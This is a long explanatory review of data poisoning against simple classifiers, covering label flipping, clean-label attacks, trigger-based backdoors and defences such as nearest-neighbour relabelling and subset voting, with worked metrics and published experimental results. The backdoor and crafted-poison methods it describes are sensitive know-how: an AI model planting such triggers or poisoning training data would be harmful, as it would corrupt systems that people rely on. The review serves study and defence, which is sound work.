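# Clean accuracy and robustness to data poisoning in simple classifiers

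## What data poisoning is and how accuracy is measured under it

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs. For example, it might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a scanned image of handwriting as a particular digit. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from a training set, which is a collection of labeled examples. Data poisoning is tampering with those examples to change what the classifier learns.

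An attacker can poison a classifier by getting material into its training set, without breaking into the finished model. People who train classifiers take much of their material from strangers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of malware detection, where the malware used for training often comes from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks), so malware writers can supply part of the training set. Poisoning also happens outside laboratories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted falsely labelled pictures to Google's image search.

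Many defences against data poisoning change the training data or how the model is trained. Some remove or relabel suspicious examples before training starts, which is called sanitisation. Others keep the model from fitting its data too closely, or train separate models on small parts of the data and take their majority vote. A defender may use such a defence for years without being attacked, and any accuracy lost in that time brings no benefit. Simple classifiers are convenient for studying this trade-off between accuracy and robustness because researchers can retrain them hundreds of times with little computation.

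### The classifiers

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features of an input, that is, on the numbers that describe it, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel. Each answer leads to another test or to a label. The learner builds the tree from the top. At each step it picks the test that divides the examples into two parts whose labels are as uniform as possible. A common measure of uniformity is the Gini impurity of a set T,

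Gini(T) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of examples in T with label i. It is zero when all the labels agree, and with two labels it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. To score a test, the learner multiplies the impurity of each part by the number of examples in it and adds the two products. The lowest score wins.

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, work through an example with 13 numbers, 7 labeled white and 6 labeled black. The test "at most 10" puts 9 numbers on one side, 7 white and 2 black, with an impurity of about 0.35. The other 4 are all black, with an impurity of 0. The score is 9 × 0.35, or about 3.1, compared with about 6.5 for the undivided set. A new number of 10 or less is then labeled white, with probability 7/9. The learner is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to an earlier split.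 A few altered examples that change the first test can therefore change everything below it, and Drews and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found tree learning unstable under small changes to the training set.

Decision trees are more often used in groups than alone. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a random resample of the data, and the trees vote on the label. In gradient boosting, which XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost implement, trees are trained in sequence, and each one corrects the errors of those before it. The two methods may react differently to wrong labels. With the usual resampling, any given example is missing from the training data of about 37% of the trees in a large forest, whereas a boosted tree concentrates on the errors of earlier trees, and a mislabelled example is likely to be among those errors.

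Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both compute a weighted sum of the features, z = w·x + b, and choose the label by the sign of z. They differ in how they find the weights. Logistic regression turns z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. A support vector machine is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Its training objective includes a penalty for each example, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yz), where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The penalty is zero for an example well inside the correct side and grows the farther an example lies on the wrong side, so a single badly placed example can pull the boundary towards itself.

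A neural network stacks many such sums. Each layer takes the outputs of the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function φ:

aᵢ = φ(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

A small network that counts as a simple classifier has one or two hidden layers between input and output. Without them, it is logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss over the training examples.

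All of these learners work from counts and sums over the training set, and planted examples enter those totals in the same way as genuine ones.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker changes

The attacker may want the classifier to perform badly overall. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it availability poisoning because a classifier that errs often enough is effectively unavailable. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the wrong label for one or a few particular inputs and does not aim to affect the rest. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger pattern and a label. Anyone who knows the trigger can add it to an input later to obtain that label, while clean accuracy may stay the same. Unlike a targeted attack, which is complete once training ends, a backdoor has no effect until someone presents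 the trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same division by goal.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker alters. Label flipping changes labels but not features. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish random flipping, which lowers accuracy across all classes, from flipping that targets one class. Label flipping is the simplest form of poisoning, but it is inefficient. NIST warns that an attacker may need to poison a large share of the examples to lower overall accuracy this way. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the features, so every tampered example still has a correct label. This restriction is realistic in cases such as malware databases, where someone who submits a file controls its contents but antivirus software assigns the label. An attacker with more control can alter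 both features and labels, as in all the main attacks of *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018).

Attackers can combine goals and means fairly freely. For example, researchers have built clean-label attacks that lower overall accuracy, target single inputs or plant backdoors. But some combinations are too easy to be interesting. NIST notes that an attacker who controls the labels can get one input misclassified just by inserting several examples with the wanted label, so most work on targeted poisoning assumes that the attacker cannot change the labels.

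An attack's strength depends heavily on the poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker controls. Ramirez and colleagues report that researchers usually cap this rate below 30%, and Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as small.

The earliest attacks date from 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the next few years of attacks, on spam filters and detectors of unusual network traffic. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines trained on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show, adding one crafted image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, which they called generally unrealistic but defended as a worst case. Backdoors in neural networks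 followed in 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*) planted them first in a digit recogniser and then in a detector of US street signs, which mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Cinà and colleagues date the first targeted attacks to the same year.

### The measures

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a spam filter trains it four times, on unpoisoned data and on poisoned data, each with and without a defence. The test set contains 1,000 emails that no attacker has tampered with, 400 spam and 600 legitimate.

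| Training data | Defence | Spam let through (of 400) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 600) | Clean accuracy | F1 for spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | None | 20 | 30 | 95% | 0.94 |
| Poisoned | None | 160 | 40 | 80% | 0.71 |
| Poisoned | Applied | 65 | 35 | 90% | 0.87 |
| Unpoisoned | Applied | 30 | 40 | 93% | 0.91 |

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test examples that a model classifies correctly, whatever data the model learned from. "Clean" describes the test set, so all four percentages in the table are clean accuracies, including the 80%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) uses the clearer term "clean-test accuracy".

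Accuracy can flatter a classifier when one label is rare. If only 5% of mail were spam, a filter that let everything through would score 95%. The F1 score guards against this. It combines precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, with recall, the share of spam that the filter blocks, in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The filter that blocks nothing has a recall and an F1 of zero. In the table, the undefended filter trained on poisoned data blocks 280 messages, of which 240 are spam. Its precision is 86% and its recall is 60%, which gives an F1 of 0.71, down from 0.94. F1 falls more steeply than accuracy because this attack mostly lets spam through. With more than two classes, a study can compute an F1 for each class and average them. Khan and Abusaqer report this average, called macro-F1, alongside accuracy.

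Attack success rate is the share of attacked test examples that receive the label the attacker wants. For backdoors, Khan and Abusaqer stamp the trigger on test images outside the wanted class and count how many the model assigns to that class. Including images already in the class would inflate the figure. Suppose the attacker of the spam filter had instead planted a backdoor, with an odd phrase as the trigger and "legitimate" as the wanted label. The owner adds the phrase to all 400 spam messages and 392 of them pass, so the attack success rate is 98%. The sound filter lets 20 of the 400 through without any trigger, so the baseline for comparison is about 5%, not zero. Ramirez and colleagues instead measure an attack's success by the accuracy the model loses, which would be close to zero for a good backdoor.

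Recovery and defence cost both compare a defended model with an undefended one, but on different training data. Recovery is the part of an attack's damage that a defence undoes. The attack on the spam filter lowered accuracy from 95% to 80%, and the defence raised it to 90%, so the recovery is 10 of the 15 points lost, or two thirds. Defence cost is the clean accuracy lost when the owner applies the defence to unpoisoned training data. For the spam filter, clean accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, so the defence cost is 2 points.

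A defence against poisoning can lower clean accuracy. Sanitisation relies on poisoned examples looking different from the rest, so it can also delete unusual genuine examples and leave the model with less data on such cases. Defences that train several models, each on a small part of the data, give each model less to learn from. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple, limits the influence of both poisoned and genuine examples. Cinà and colleagues report that more strongly regularised classifiers tend to resist poisoning better but have slightly lower clean accuracy. A defence can in principle raise clean accuracy if the original data contained accidental labelling mistakes and the defence happened to remove them.

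The 5-point gap between 95% and 90% combines any accuracy lost to the defence itself with any damage the poisoning still does, and the 90% figure alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a second defence gives 90% accuracy whether or not the training data is poisoned. It cancels the attack completely but lowers accuracy by 5 points even when there is no attack. A third defence gives 90% with poisoned data and 95% with unpoisoned data, so it does not lower accuracy by itself but leaves a third of the poisoning damage in place. A study that reports only the defended accuracy on poisoned data would describe all three defences identically, and adding the undefended accuracies of 95% and 80% would not distinguish them. Measuring the accuracy lost to the defence itself requires training the defended model on unpoisoned data and reporting the result.

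The missing number decides whether the defence is worth having. Let q be the chance that an attacker has poisoned the training set. The undefended filter has an expected accuracy of 95 − 15q and the defended one of 93 − 3q, and the defence comes out ahead once q exceeds 1/6. In general the threshold is

defence cost / (defence cost + recovery).

For the defence that scores 90% with or without an attack, the threshold is 5/15, so the owner should switch it on only if they think the chance of an attack is at least one in three. For the defence that loses no clean accuracy, the threshold is zero. This calculation makes two generous simplifications, treating every lost point as equally bad and assuming a single known attack.

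The accuracy lost to a defence is also harder to measure than the accuracy lost to an attack, because it tends to be smaller. A loss of two percentage points on 1,000 emails is 20 emails. If the owner tested the filters with and without the defence on separate samples of that size, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and a defence that had no effect on accuracy would occasionally show a gap of 2 points. Testing both filters on the same emails reduces this error. Retraining also adds variation. Biggio and colleagues, using 100 training images and 500 for validation, found that the error varied widely from run to run and attributed this to the small samples.

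## Experiments that poison simple classifiers with no defence in place

Khan and Abusaqer trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest of 100 trees, all undefended, on clean and poisoned versions of the same data. They used poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The data came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. Both collections have ten classes, and each image is greyscale and 28 pixels square, so a classifier receives 784 numbers per image. Khan and Abusaqer drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each collection.

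### Random label flips

In their first experiment, Khan and Abusaqer picked training images at random and replaced each label with a random wrong one. At a rate of 20%, this changed 1,600 labels. The table gives the clean accuracy of each model without poisoning and the percentage points it lost at each rate.

| Data | Model | Accuracy without poisoning | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
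| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

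The forest never lost more than 0.75 points, while both linear models lost about 5 points or more at the highest rate. Macro-F1 fell by almost as much as accuracy, which suggests that the damage was spread across the classes.

Each figure comes from a single run with one random seed. The forest's largest loss is 15 of the 2,000 test images. Its accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST, so the experiment cannot distinguish a small loss from none. Chance could also explain why the support vector machine lost more at 10% than at 20% on Fashion-MNIST. The difference is 12 images, and the standard error at an accuracy of about 70% is one point. But logistic regression got 141 more MNIST images wrong at the 20% rate than without poisoning, far too many to attribute to the choice of test images. The gap between the forest and the linear models is therefore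 probably real, at least for these models and settings.

The support vector machine's settings may partly explain its sensitivity to wrong labels. Before poisoning, its accuracy on MNIST was 84%, 6 points below logistic regression, although both draw linear boundaries and learned from the same images. That suggests the model was poorly tuned and perhaps already overfitting its 8,000 examples, which would make wrong labels unusually harmful.

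### Why a random forest tolerates scattered flips

A decision tree divides the data into regions and gives each region the most common label among its training images. Suppose a region contains only images of the digit 3, and an attacker flips 20% of all labels at random. About 80% of the images in the region keep the label 3, and each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 2%, so 3 is still by far the most common. With ten classes, the correct label stays the most common on average until the attacker has flipped 90% of the labels.

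With two classes, all the flipped labels go to the same wrong class, which becomes the majority once more than 50% are flipped. The number of classes matters most in small regions. In a region with five examples of one class, randomly flipping 20% of the training labels produces a wrong majority about 6% of the time with two classes and about 1.4% of the time with ten, if ties are broken at random. A forest that does well at classifying ten digits may therefore do worse as a spam filter, which has only two classes.

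Trees in a forest often grow until their regions contain only one or two training examples. Such a tree may repeat a flipped label for roughly one test image in five. But each tree learns from a different resample and draws different regions, so the trees tend to land on different flipped examples. If their errors were independent, about 80 of the 100 trees would vote for the correct label, and each wrong label would get about two votes. Real trees are less independent because their resamples overlap.

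Random flips also tend to leave the choice of splits intact, as Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved for two classes. Let η be the probability that a label is flipped, and let p be the share of one class among the examples at some point in the tree. In a large sample, flipping changes p to (1 − 2η)p + η. The Gini impurity G of those examples becomes

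(1 − 2η)²G + 2η(1 − η).

The second term is the same for every group of examples, so it cancels when the learner compares the impurity before and after a split, leaving the original reduction in impurity multiplied by (1 − 2η)². When 20% of the labels are flipped, this factor is 0.36 for every possible split, so the best split stays the same. The majority class in a leaf also stays the same as long as η is below one half, because the difference between the two class shares is multiplied by 1 − 2η, which is then positive. Ghosh and colleagues extend the argument to random forests. However, the proof requires many examples at every split, and near the bottom of a tree there may be only a handful, so chance can change how the splits rank.

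Linear models lack this protection. All the training examples share one set of weights, and flipping the label of an example deep inside its own class gives it a very large penalty. Training then shifts the boundary to reduce that penalty, even though the new boundary fits the correctly labelled examples less well. Ghosh and colleagues note that neither the logistic loss nor the hinge loss meets a known condition that guarantees tolerance of uniform random flips.

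Other results only partly match those of Khan and Abusaqer. In *A Structured Approach to the Analysis of Remote Sensing Images* (2019), a random forest's error stayed fairly flat with up to 10% of labels randomly flipped, while a logistic regression's error rose notably. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), forests trained on four datasets lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew.

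The clearest counterexample is *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025). Bhargava and Stamp trained ten models to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families and randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The random forest was among the most accurate models without poisoning, at about 98%, but its accuracy fell almost linearly until 60% of the labels were wrong, and Bhargava and Stamp judged it the least robust of the ten. XGBoost and LightGBM did only slightly better. The accuracy of a support vector machine and a fully connected neural network hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong.

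Majority voting alone would not produce that decline, because with seven classes and half the labels flipped, the correct label is still six times as common as any wrong one. A straight-line fall is closer to what would happen if a model repeated the labels of individual training examples, so the trees may have been too deep, too few or too similar for voting to help. The families were also very unequal in size, from 53 programs to 4,360. The paper also describes the data inconsistently, placing the flipped labels in the test set in its introduction and in the training set in its account of the experiments. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that forests are robust and linear models fragile regardless of the data and settings.

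### Backdoors in the same three models

In their second experiment, Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square on the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% for every model, dataset and poisoning rate. On MNIST, the forest assigned every stamped test image to class 0 at all three poisoning rates.

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.15 points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST it fell by less than a point, except with the support vector machine at the 20% rate, which lost 3.3 points. The forest had the best clean accuracy of the three models and also learned the backdoor most reliably.

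The forest could withstand 1,600 random flips on MNIST but learned the backdoor from 400 images, because the stamped images have something in common besides their wrong label. The corner of a genuine MNIST image is almost always black, so testing whether a single corner pixel is bright separates the stamped images from the rest. The bright side contains only stamped images, all labelled 0, so the tree predicts 0 there. A tree also has many chances to find this test. If it considers 28 randomly chosen pixels at each split, a common choice when there are 784, at least one of the nine stamped pixels is available at more than a quarter of the splits. A linear model can learn the same link by giving those nine pixels large weights in favour of class 0, which barely affects ordinary digits because their corner pixels are close to zero.

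A forest's tolerance of wrong labels therefore depends on the labels being scattered. Deliberately chosen flips harm trees far more than random ones, and one copied row can defeat a forest. The backdoor results don't establish the minimum amount of poison needed, since the attack nearly always succeeded even at the lowest rate Khan and Abusaqer tried.

### Small neural networks

Random or simple label flips barely lower the accuracy of small neural networks trained on MNIST, so researchers have mostly tried crafted images instead. To craft them well, an attacker has to predict how they will affect training. This is manageable for a linear support vector machine, because its training problem has a single best solution. Training a neural network can lead to many different solutions, and predicting the outcome takes much more computation.

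In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) attacked three models trained on 42,000 MNIST images: logistic regression, a three-layer fully connected network, and a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The attacker added images equal to 3% of the training set and left their labels unchanged. Lu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure but had never seen the test images.

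The losses were 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points. These were small, but the losses on the two networks were larger than earlier attacks had achieved. One older attack took 2,153 hours of computation on the convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks were generally more robust than logistic regression, and that the convolutional network was the most robust.

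A year later, the same researchers published a much stronger attack. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first altered a model's weights directly until it performed badly, then looked for poisoned images that would lead training towards those weights. The table compares the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, with 3% poison in each case.

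| Model | Accuracy without poisoning | Simple label flips | 2022 attack | 2023 attack | 2023 attack, pixel values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 | 11.3 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.6 | 5.9 |

The convolutional network was no longer the hardest to poison, so a small loss under one attack may only mean that the attack is weak. The last column matters because the 2023 attack could produce pixel values that no genuine image contains. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the losses fell by roughly 40 to 50% but were still well above those of the 2022 attack.

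Lu and colleagues also found a limit on what poisoning can do. During training, each example pushes the weights in some direction, and training settles where the pushes cancel. With logistic regression, a poisoned example can push towards a given harmful set of weights only up to a fixed strength. Below a poisoning rate that can be calculated in advance, no choice of poisoned examples can produce exactly those weights. For the harmful models they targeted on MNIST, Lu and colleagues estimated this threshold at between 0.98 and 2.48 poisoned examples for every clean one. An attack can still do damage without reaching its target, as the losses at 3% show.

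*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent (2025)* describes a stronger attack, tested on a network larger than the simple classifiers considered here. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker replaced 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. Under the same conditions, with the poison restricted to valid images, the 2023 attack lowered accuracy by less than one point. The researchers had modified the network to make the attack easier to compute. The same poisoned images lowered the accuracy of an ordinary version from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the effect remained.

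In the newest result for a small network, *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attacked a fully connected MNIST network that uses the common activation function φ(z) = max(0, z). A unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If that happens for every training image, training can no longer adjust the unit through its output, and the unit may stay inactive permanently. Li and colleagues designed images to push units into this state and added 200 of them to 60,000 genuine ones, an increase of 0.33%. After five passes through the data, the network usually reached 86–88% accuracy instead of about 96%.

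Li and colleagues repeated the attack for each digit, giving all 200 images the same label, and tried two ways of generating the images. In 17 of the 20 cases, the loss of accuracy remained at the end of the fifth pass. In the other three, the network stayed close to its normal accuracy or largely recovered. It also recovered when the attacker added 2,000 images, ten times as many, spread over all ten labels. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a network that had stopped recognising one digit would lose about 8 to 10 points, but they report only overall accuracy.

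Li and colleagues ran each case once, with one random seed, and trained for only five passes, compared with 100 in Lu and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Some of the accuracy losses they measured might disappear with more training, so it is too early to conclude that 0.33% poison permanently lowers a small network's accuracy by 9 points.

### Which data are hard to poison

The training data can matter more than the choice of attack. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried four leading attacks on linear support vector machines and logistic regression, with 3% poison. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied enormously between datasets. The table shows the results of the best attack on the support vector machine. The pattern for logistic regression was similar.

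| Data | Error without poisoning | Increase in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income from census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs or fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
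| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data after a linear model has reduced every input x to one number, w·x. Separation is the distance between the average values of this number in the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes. Room is the distance between the highest and lowest values that a valid poisoned example could have. Moving the boundary a little misclassifies few examples when the classes are far apart and tightly packed. If there is little room, a poisoned example cannot lie far enough out to have a large effect on the boundary.

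Suya and colleagues also proved an upper limit for linear models. With the hinge loss, and ignoring any penalty on the size of the weights, the error after the best possible attack is at most

L + ε(1 + Size),

where L is the average loss of the clean model on clean data, ε is the number of poisoned examples as a fraction of the clean ones, and Size is the room. At ε = 3%, a Size of 10 adds 0.33 to the limit. A Size of 100 adds about 3, which makes the limit useless, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

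A model's error rate on clean data is a poor predictor of how well it will resist poisoning. The Adult classifier was wrong on more than a fifth of clean test examples, yet poisoning raised its error rate by only 3.2 percentage points. On the Enron emails, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of examples nearest the boundary, which made the rest very easy to classify, but poisoning still raised the error rate by 33.1 points.

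These are correlations across a handful of datasets. Suya and colleagues suspect that separation, spread and room cause the differences, and in a preliminary experiment on the digits 1 and 7, vulnerability changed gradually as they gradually changed one factor. Their exact results on optimal attacks cover only a simplified one-dimensional case, so a stronger attack could still break a dataset that now seems robust.

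The size of the training set also matters. A single crafted image did far more damage in the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, which used 100 training images, than 3% poison did on the digits 1 and 7 in the table above. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks on this pair of digits became less effective as the training set grew, with the poisoning rate held at 3%. Experiments on a few hundred or a thousand images can therefore exaggerate the danger to a larger system. MNIST can also understate the danger, because several pairs of digits are unusually easy to separate, and a spam filter may be closer to the Enron case.

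### From laboratory results to deployed systems

The crafted attacks in these experiments assume an attacker who knows the model, the training procedure and usually all the training data. Few real attackers know that much, so the measured losses may be too high. However, researchers can only test the attacks they have thought of, so stronger attacks may cause larger losses. For example, the measured loss for the small convolutional network grew from 1.1 to 9.6 points in a year, with the same network and poisoning rate.

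Experimenters also choose the poisoning rate. Khan and Abusaqer's lowest rate, 5%, meant 400 tampered images. For a system that learns from ten million examples, 5% would be half a million, and the experiment does not show whether an attacker could get that many past the people and filters that control the data. The rate an attacker can achieve depends on who can submit examples, how many they can submit and whether anyone checks them.

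Researchers in a laboratory also have clean data for comparison. They know which training examples they altered, can train a second model without them, and can test on data that no attacker has touched. The owner of a deployed classifier may have none of these advantages. If the training and test examples come from the same users, poison can enter both, and measured accuracy may stay high while real accuracy falls.

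Most of these experiments measure a fall in overall accuracy. Suya and colleagues note that targeted attacks, or attacks on a particular group of inputs, may be closer to what real attackers want. Such attacks could succeed while barely changing any of the accuracies reported here.

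## Experiments that test defences on decision trees and small neural networks

Someone defending a training set doesn't know which examples an attacker has changed, or whether there was an attack. Researchers have tested three main approaches on simple classifiers. Relabelling corrects labels that disagree with those of similar examples. Subset voting leaves the data unchanged but limits how many models each example can influence. Clustering looks for groups of suspicious examples.

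### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

For each training example, the defender finds the N other examples with the most similar features. If the proportion of these neighbours that share one label is above a threshold η, the defender gives the example that label. The defender can then repeat the process on the relabelled data. The training set stays the same size.

Suppose N is 8 and η is 0.6, so relabelling gives an email the label shared by at least five of its eight neighbours. An attacker has randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a set of spam and legitimate emails. If a flipped spam email lies among other spam, there is a 99.5% chance that at least five neighbours still have the correct label and relabelling repairs it. The chance that flipped neighbours overturn a correct label is about 0.04%.

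These odds hold only if the flips are rare and scattered. If an attacker has flipped two thirds of the labels in a region, relabelling has a 74% chance of changing a correct label there to a wrong one, increasing the number of wrong labels overall.

Relabelling lowers clean accuracy when genuine examples differ from their neighbours. With the settings above, it changes the label of every example in an isolated group of four or fewer, because each has at most three neighbours with its own label and at least five with the other. Four genuine spam emails that closely resemble bank statements would all be relabelled "legitimate", and the filter would learn to let such messages through. Repeated passes can also relabel larger groups, starting at their edges. Overall accuracy may barely fall because these cases are rare.

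### Subset voting

In subset voting, the defender divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part and labels new inputs by majority vote. The defender often divides the set with a hash function, which turns the content of each example into a number that determines its part. This number looks random but is always the same for the same content.

If the training set is split into parts that do not overlap and one model is trained on each, a poisoned example can change only one model's vote. This makes it possible to prove that small amounts of poison cannot change a prediction. In practice, the defence can help even against poison spread evenly over the parts. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, each part has about 10% wrong labels, but the vote cancels many of the models' individual mistakes, as it does in a random forest. Models trained on separate parts share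 no wrong labels, unlike the trees of a random forest, which share many training examples and therefore some of the wrong labels.

Having less data per model matters most for rare cases. If a defender splits 2,100 emails among 21 models, each gets 100. A rare kind of fraud with 42 examples in the full set would appear about twice in each part, so most models might not learn to recognise it and would outvote the few that did. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) warn that splitting the data into many parts may be impractical in security applications, where malicious examples are often scarce.

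### Both defences against carefully chosen label flips

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, tested relabelling and subset voting against an attacker who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. The attacker chooses which labels to flip by estimating how much each flip would reduce the model's accuracy, and can flip up to 10% of the training labels. The results are for random forests of 7 to 15 trees rather than single trees. Each tree learned from the full training set instead of a random resample, so every flipped label reached every tree. These forests may therefore have been easier to poison than the 100-tree forests of Khan and Abusaqer.

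The table gives the F1 scores for the stronger version of the attack, which flipped 10% of all training labels, all in one class, called the positive class. The second column estimates the share of that class affected, based on the class sizes. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that the positive class is the smaller one in every dataset except Breast Cancer, so the estimates assume this.

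| Data | Positive labels flipped | F1 without poisoning | F1 with poisoning | After relabelling | With subset voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (musk and other molecules) | about two thirds | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | about 40% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (spam and legitimate email) | about 25% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast Cancer | about 16% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

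On Wine, both defences recovered a little more than half of the lost F1. On Breast Cancer, relabelling recovered nearly all of it and subset voting recovered all of it, although the test set has only about 114 cases and the two defences differ by about four of them. On Musk2, relabelling recovered a third of the lost F1 and subset voting less than a quarter. Across all four datasets and both versions of the attack, each defence raised F1 by 0.15 on average, but the forests remained 0.16 to 0.17 below their original scores.

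Calzavara and colleagues attribute the good result on Breast Cancer to the simplicity of the data. A tree with a single test already reaches an F1 of 0.95, so the classes are easy to tell apart. The result may also be due to the share of flipped labels in the attacked class, because the forests ended up closer to their original scores where this share was smaller, whichever defence they used. When an attacker has flipped about two thirds of the positive labels, as on Musk2, most of a positive example's neighbours may carry the wrong label, and so may most positive examples in each part of the data. Neither defence can then rely on the majority being correct. The same 10% poisoning rate can therefore flip very different shares of a class's labels, depending on how the attacker spreads the flips and how rare the attacked class is.

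Accuracy hides much of this damage when the attacked class is rare. On Musk2, where musk molecules make up 15% of the data, accuracy fell only from 96% to 88%. Relabelling raised it to 90%, six points below the original, but the forest still recognised musk poorly, with an F1 of 0.55.

Every defended forest learned from poisoned data, so these results measure recovery from poisoning, not how much the defence lowers the score on clean data. If poisoning doesn't improve a defended forest, the forest should score at least as well with the same settings and no poison. The gap between its score here and the original score is then an upper limit on the drop the defence causes on clean data. For subset voting, the limit is about zero on Breast Cancer, 0.06 on Spambase and 0.18 on Wine. On Musk2 it is 0.38, which is too high to be informative.

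The experiment may overstate how well the defences would work in practice. Calzavara and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for relabelling and 32 for subset voting, and kept the combination with the highest F1 on a validation set. A defender would need validation labels that no attacker had touched to do the same. The attacker also planned the label flips against an undefended forest. An attacker who knew about the defence might choose different labels and do more damage.

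### The cost of subset voting when there is no attack

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* measures defence cost directly. The researchers split the training data into between 3 and 21 equal, non-overlapping parts, trained a complete random forest on each part and combined the forests' predictions by voting. They tested this with unpoisoned data and with 10% to 35% of the labels flipped at random, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of a single undefended forest and of groups of 3 and 21 forests. The "Cost" column gives the defence cost in percentage points.

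| Data | Forests | No poison | Cost | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1 | 91.9 | – | 88.4 | 84.3 | 69.5 |
| Musk2 | 3 | 91.1 | 0.7 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 75.7 |
| Musk2 | 21 | 88.2 | 3.7 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Android malware | 1 | 98.8 | – | 96.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Android malware | 3 | 98.5 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 84.0 |
| Android malware | 21 | 97.1 | 1.7 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
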